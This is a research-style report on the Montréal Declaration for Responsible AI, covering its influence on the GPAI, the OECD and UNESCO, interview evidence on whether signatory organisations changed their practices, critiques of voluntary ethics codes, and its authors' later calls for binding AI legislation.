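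The official accounts agree. The release reproduced in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents the GPAI as the result of two years' work by French diplomats and Canadian partners to carry out the June 2018 statement. In a September 2024 joint declaration (Government of Canada, 2024), the French and Canadian governments again credited their successive G7 presidencies. The governments were crediting themselves and were unlikely to stress a university's contribution, but their account fits the documents from the time, and no rival account has comparable support.

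The evidence supports at most an indirect effect. The workshops of early 2018 may have helped make Canadian ministers want to lead on responsible AI, and Bengio's reputation certainly helped Montreal. Showing a direct effect would require a negotiator's testimony or a briefing note that cites the draft.

### The OECD's principles

The Future Society reports that researchers who drafted the Montréal Declaration had been involved in international work, and gives UNESCO as an example, but not the OECD. They are sometimes credited with contributing to both organisations' standards. The Declaration's website posts both organisations' recommendations among its news items, which may give the impression that the Declaration's team worked on each.

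The evidence is against the Declaration having had any formal role at the OECD. An expert group's work informed the OECD's draft Recommendation, and the OECD's list of participants does not include Bengio, Dilhac, Régis, Christophe Abrassart or Joëlle Pineau, either as members or as outside contributors. Canada's member was Elissa Strome of CIFAR, which also had a representative on the Declaration's steering committee, so Strome could well have known the text. The Declaration could plausibly have influenced the group this way, but there is no evidence that it did.

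### UNESCO's Open Dialogue

The claim about UNESCO is much better supported, though it concerns the Declaration's method more than its principles. In March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI (UNESCO, *Final Report of the Rapporteur*, 2021). It then consulted the public through an online survey, national and regional consultations, and a deliberation among citizens and other interested people. Algora Lab and Mila ran the deliberation, known as the Open Dialogue on AI Ethics. It took place between 15 July and 10 August 2020 (Algora Lab, *ODAI UNESCO*, 2020).

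The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* counts about 50 activities and 611 participants from 54 countries, and says the dialogue used the Declaration's co-construction method. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne et al., 2021) describes 37 workshops in which groups of eight to ten people spent two hours and 45 minutes on a theme such as education or access to data. They discussed an imagined use of AI, then judged whether the draft's recommendations were relevant, sufficient and practical. Another 324 people attended 11 shorter online sessions, which the organisers admit left less time for argument and did not fully achieve the aims of deliberation.

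Noiseau and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not representative. About 73% had a university degree, and 65% of those who answered a survey were aged 18 to 34. Indigenous participants from several countries criticised the consultation as tokenistic, saying that UNESCO had brought them in late and that the agenda seemed settled in advance. The organisers partly accepted the criticism, since experts had written the draft before anyone consulted Indigenous peoples specifically.

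This influence through shared authorship is documented. Dilhac co-wrote the article, and his laboratory took its method from one project to the other. The effect on UNESCO's final text is less certain. Noiseau and colleagues believe the dialogue made unique contributions to it, but they ran the exercise, and theirs was one of three strands. Representatives of 102 member states then negotiated over the experts' draft. In November 2021 all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which also credits Mila and Algora Lab with leading the deliberation.

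Mila has continued to work with United Nations bodies. It worked with UNESCO to edit *Missing Links in AI Governance*, a collection of 18 articles on neglected problems, and with UN-Habitat, the programme for sustainable cities, to produce a white paper for urban planners. The Montréal Declaration's page *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* lists both. The page describes a Montreal hospital's guide as based on the ten principles, but its short descriptions of these two publications include no such claim. Both are good evidence of Mila's international standing, but their connection with the Declaration seems to be mainly that Mila supports it.

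### The GPAI today

The GPAI has since become part of the OECD's work on AI. Its secretariat was already at the OECD under an agreement that expired in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a replacement. They could then either move the secretariat elsewhere or create a joint partnership under the GPAI name (GPAI, 2024). They chose the partnership, partly to reduce costs and duplication, and it began in July 2024.

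Membership has grown from 29 to 46 countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation and pay €20,000 a year. Montreal still has one of three expert centres, with Paris and Tokyo. That centre, CEIMIA, has a seat on the steering group and can propose projects, but it is only an observer in the plenary, which must approve any work that carries GPAI's name.

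Canada has also signed a very different text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris call. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers this large are hard to find among the Montreal Declaration's signatories, although Google and Meta did not sign the Paris text either. Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down. The Paris text does not mention the Montreal Declaration, but it also omits the GPAI and the OECD's principles, and it deals mainly with the most advanced models.

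## Has signing changed what organisations do?

There is little evidence that signing the Declaration has changed how organisations behave. Two accounts address the question directly: a small 2023 interview study and a 2024 assessment by someone who used to work on the project. Both come from people connected with the Declaration, and neither found much change. Some institutions have turned the principles into guides and questionnaires, and one start-up founder says the principles affected the design of a product.

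### The 2023 interviews

Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics at Grenoble and the Sorbonne, spent the autumn of 2023 at Mila studying the Declaration's impact on organisations. He contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations, and his report summarises 11 interviews, a participation rate of roughly 7%. Abitbol's slides had listed 198 signatory organisations two years earlier, so the interviews covered less than 6% of that total. Bretel also searched company websites and other documents, but he does not report separately what he found there.

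The interviewees included artists and people from investment funds, software publishers, start-ups, human rights institutes and centres that help people in difficulty. Bretel kept their names confidential, so readers cannot check their answers against what their organisations do.

Some signatories said they signed because a period of reflection, alone or with colleagues, had made them want to commit themselves further. Others had reasons that had little to do with AI. They had experienced harassment, intimidation, bereavement, plagiarism or identity theft, which strengthened their need for ethics, and the Declaration met that need. The most serious cases led to legal action.

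These answers fit one of Bretel's main findings, that many signatories treated the text as a general ethics charter rather than one specifically for AI. An organisation that barely uses computers may have had no AI practice to change.

Bretel then focused on the principle of responsibility, which interviewees understood in very different ways. One interviewee said the engineers at their organisation had delegated responsibility to an ethicist, who supervised the project from design to market. The same interviewee thought designers should answer for whatever their algorithms do, which is hard to reconcile with that delegation. A software company whose product goes into other firms' devices accepted responsibility for the software's results and worked on making it robust, but thought its share of the responsibility was small. An organisation in the social economy (cooperatives and non-profits)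 pointed to its voting rules, under which each person has one vote, however much capital they hold, and the community elects the board.

None of these interviewees is on record saying that the practice began after they signed. The voting rule almost certainly predates signing, since cooperatives normally work that way. Another interviewee, apparently from a professional body, described informing and inspecting members, which can lead to investigations of misconduct. Quebec's professional orders had these duties long before the Declaration.

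Much of the rest is aspiration. Four of the 11 summaries begin with "il faut" (roughly "one must") and call for making models easier to audit, teaching young people responsibility, encouraging social inclusion and guaranteeing security. Interviewees who raised the democratic participation principle took it to mean wider access to AI and data, or a greater say for citizens in public decisions. Bretel records no discussion of that principle's most demanding clause, on opening code to the authorities, though one interviewee wanted outsiders to be able to audit models.

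Bretel concluded that organisations care about responsibility for their products but are still working out the ethical and legal issues. Many used "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics, which makes it hard to say what applying the principle would involve.

Even a more positive result would have been weak evidence that signing changes what organisations do. Organisations that agree to an interview about ethics probably take the subject more seriously than those that ignore the request. Bretel had no comparison group of non-signatories and no record of what his interviewees did before they signed. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the Declaration's lead author, was one of his three supervisors. The Université de Montréal and Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research placements, helped pay for the study. If these connections affected the findings, they probably made them more favourable to the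 Declaration.

### Congost's assessment

At the industry day in June 2024, Antoine Congost of IVADO said the declaration's practical effect was limited, or at least hard to assess. According to his summary in *Action IA*, most signatories still consider the text relevant, but few report any change within their own organisation.

He thinks part of the problem is money. Companies believe ethics makes them less competitive, particularly in an industry that values accumulating personal data, and the regulations or certificates that might reward responsible conduct are too rare or too weak. Signatories also find the principles theoretical and hard to apply, even though 62 clauses spell them out. They want training and help with interpretation.

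Organisations gain a better reputation from signing the Declaration. Congost says that it lets them show their commitment to responsible AI, which helps them attract staff, funding and partners, and he lists this among its successes. The success is mixed because an organisation can gain this reputation as soon as it signs, whether or not it changes anything.

Congost's assessment draws on Bretel's report, which he links to, and repeats its finding about the general ethics charter. He doesn't say how many organisations his other conclusions are based on, so the two accounts may rely partly on the same few interviews.

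### What the project counts as success

The Montréal Declaration team's report on 2018 to 2022 (Montréal Declaration, 2022) lists the main outreach and implementation initiatives that used the principles or took inspiration from them, and sets priorities for increasing the Declaration's influence and applying its principles more widely. The report covers activity more than change, because a new guide appears on such a list as an achievement whether or not anyone uses it.

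The Montréal Declaration's web page lists ten linked initiatives. At least eight involve Mila, Algora Lab, Obvia, the university's hospital or one of the Declaration's authors. They include the AMF's recommendations on finance. None comes from a company that develops AI.

### Guides, a charter and a product

CHUM, the Université de Montréal's teaching hospital, launched an online guide in March 2022 for people who develop or use AI in health care. Congost says the guide helps entrepreneurs build the Declaration's principles into their projects. Neither he nor the Declaration's website gives the number of users or an example of a project that the guide changed. CHUM signed the Declaration, but as the university's own hospital it might have written the guide without signing.

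Obvia's question grid is easier to judge because anyone can read it. *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021) turns the ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design, operate or manage AI systems. For most questions, a team picks an answer on a scale from "a lot" to "no" and writes down what would improve the result. Under equity, for example, the team considers whether its system could lead to discrimination and how to reduce that risk. Under responsibility, it considers whether humans make or validate the decisions the system recommends.

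The grid is less demanding than the Declaration. The Declaration calls for public authorities to be able to inspect the code of any algorithm, while the matching question in the grid covers only whether auditors and inspectors can access and understand how the system operates. The grid has no passing score, and teams do not have to show anyone their answers, so a team could admit to serious problems and carry on as before. But a team that fills it in honestly will have a written list of its system's weak points and some proposed remedies, which is more than signing requires.

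There is some sign of demand for the grid. An organisation that Marchildon and colleagues do not name commissioned it, and the organisation's employees commented on earlier versions. At the industry day, Barbara Decelle of IVADO described a programme to help organisations with six chatbot projects, using tools such as Obvia's grid or the OECD's framework. She said that start-ups and smaller firms struggle to pay for this sort of work and to find experts in several disciplines. A free questionnaire helps more with the cost than with finding experts.

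Mila's internal charter is the weakest of the examples. Congost says that several organisations, including Mila and Obvia, incorporated the Declaration into their internal charters or drew on it, but doesn't say what those charters require. Given Yoshua Bengio's role in both Mila and the Declaration, it would be surprising if Mila's charter had ignored the Declaration.

The start-up EmoScienS is the clearest case of a company linking specific product features to the Declaration. Pierrich Plusquellec, a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-founded it in 2019. Its software reads users' facial expressions while they are at a screen, and a private dashboard helps them notice and regulate their emotions. Plusquellec says the team worked with Obvia from early on and based its design choices on the Declaration's principles. The company stores no images, users decide when to turn the software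 on, and only they can see their data. These are real protections in a field where, Plusquellec notes, others have built tools to monitor children's attention in China.

However, this account comes only from Plusquellec, who is also Obvia's scientific director for collaboration with industry and helped revise the document that contains it. The team also had other guidance. Vincent Gautrais and Nicolas Aubin spent two years helping it with a data-protection impact assessment, and two master's students studied the ethics and social acceptability of the technology. The company declared its register to Quebec's privacy regulator, but Quebec law already requires this for biometric databases. The Declaration's principles may well have helped, but a team with this much advice would probably have decided against storing images anyway.

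These are examples of using the Declaration, which doesn't require signing it. They are evidence that the text can be useful to people who already want to act on it, but much weaker evidence about the typical signatory.

### The case against voluntary principles

In *Responsible AI*, McGill law professor Jennifer Raso (2024) treats the Declaration as part of a movement in which the technology sector tries to govern itself through broad commitments that lack "teeth". Raso compares these commitments with the codes of regulated professions. A code for engineers or lawyers can be just as vague, but it is enforced through a licensing system, which the Declaration lacks, with officials who investigate complaints and impose penalties.

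Raso also objects that the Declaration treats the harms of AI as future risks. In Raso's account, the workshops seem to have focused on hypothetical cases instead of existing tools for border security, facial recognition and risk assessment. If that is right, an organisation could sign in good faith without closely examining the systems it already runs. Raso is less convincing when suggesting that the text accepts hierarchies of race and gender, because the first clause of the equity principle rules out discrimination on ethnic and sexual grounds, among others.

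The sociologist Jonathan Roberge and colleagues, whose work Raso summarises, come closer to calling the Declaration publicity. They argue that it mentions dangers mainly to signal awareness of them, and that this neutralises criticism by absorbing it. Congost's point about reputation is consistent with their argument, but also with the more innocent explanation that organisations which care about ethics like to be known for it.

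The best experiment on whether a code of ethics changes decisions tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, rather than the Montreal Declaration. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no evidence that this changed their decisions.

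Reading a code during a survey is much less exposure than years of training at work, and answers about imaginary cases may not match behaviour. Still, the result is evidence against expecting developers to absorb principles just because their organisation has signed or published them. No comparable test of the Declaration seems to exist. Raso searched for published articles on it and found only six, none by a legal scholar, so outside researchers have barely studied the text, let alone its effects on signatories.

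### Teaching, meeting and preparing for law

Supporters reply that such a text has its effect earlier, by educating people and bringing them together before laws exist. There is good evidence of the teaching, though on a modest scale. The Montréal Declaration's *News about the declaration* reports that about 40 people from 20 countries attended the first summer school on responsible AI and human rights, which Mila and the Université de Montréal held in June 2023. The organisers planned for 40 again in 2024. A toolkit for Quebec's secondary schools and colleges, which includes the Declaration's co-construction method, could reach far more people, but the project gives no figures for its use.

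The project has also kept people talking to each other. In February 2023, Bengio, Dilhac, Catherine Régis and other authors met Mexican researchers interested in applying the principles in the state of Jalisco. The playwright Dominique Leclerc filmed the discussions as research for a play about responsible AI. The Montréal Declaration's *Roundtable* (2023) says the participants discussed which practices would apply the principles concretely, a question the authors still regarded as open more than four years after the launch.

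Congost says that the principles get entrepreneurs to think early about the effects of their products and to prepare for future regulations. The point about preparing for regulations is the most persuasive of the replies. For instance, a firm that had already arranged for employees to review automated decisions would have found Quebec's privacy reform easier to comply with. But this benefit depends on the laws being passed, and Canada's general AI bill died in Parliament.

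Voluntary ethics might even help to delay laws. One of Bretel's interviewees, who thought law was powerful but slow, said that ethicists were regulating new technologies for longer and longer because this was cheaper and more flexible for organisations. A lawyer close to the same organisation was angry with ethicists for taking over what should have been lawyers' work.

Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, a philosophy teacher who also trains organisations in AI ethics, took a middle position at the industry day. Sabourin Laflamme said that hundreds of charters and codes have had limited effects so far, but that law will not make ethics obsolete because people still have to decide which lawful technologies are worth having. This is a good argument for ethical reflection but a weaker one for signing a declaration, since an organisation can sign without much reflection.

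### Calls for binding rules

Some of the people who wrote the Declaration have pressed for legislation. Régis told a parliamentary committee studying Bill C-27 that Canada urgently needed a better legal framework for AI. Régis said this had been "my view for the past five years" (transcript on openparliament.ca), or since roughly the Declaration's launch.

Bengio's calls have received more attention. On 25 July 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and the Montréal Declaration's *Article de presse* page carries the headline "Canadian AI pioneer brings plea to U.S. Congress: Pass a law now". In 2024 he urged Canadian parliamentarians to legislate quickly. That September he co-initiated a milder statement, Mila's *La déclaration de Manhattan* (2024), which calls for an inclusive, worldwide effort to understand AI's risks as a basis for effective governance. In September 2025 he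 signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a call for governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026.

These calls imply that Bengio does not think voluntary commitments are enough, at least for the most powerful systems, but he is not rejecting the Declaration. His main concern since 2023 has been catastrophic harm from advanced AI. None of the largest developers seems to have signed the Declaration, so even full compliance by its signatories would have done almost nothing to reduce that risk.

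The Declaration also depends on government action. A company can sign up to its clauses on code and safety tests, but most industries will have no authority to receive the code until a legislature creates one.
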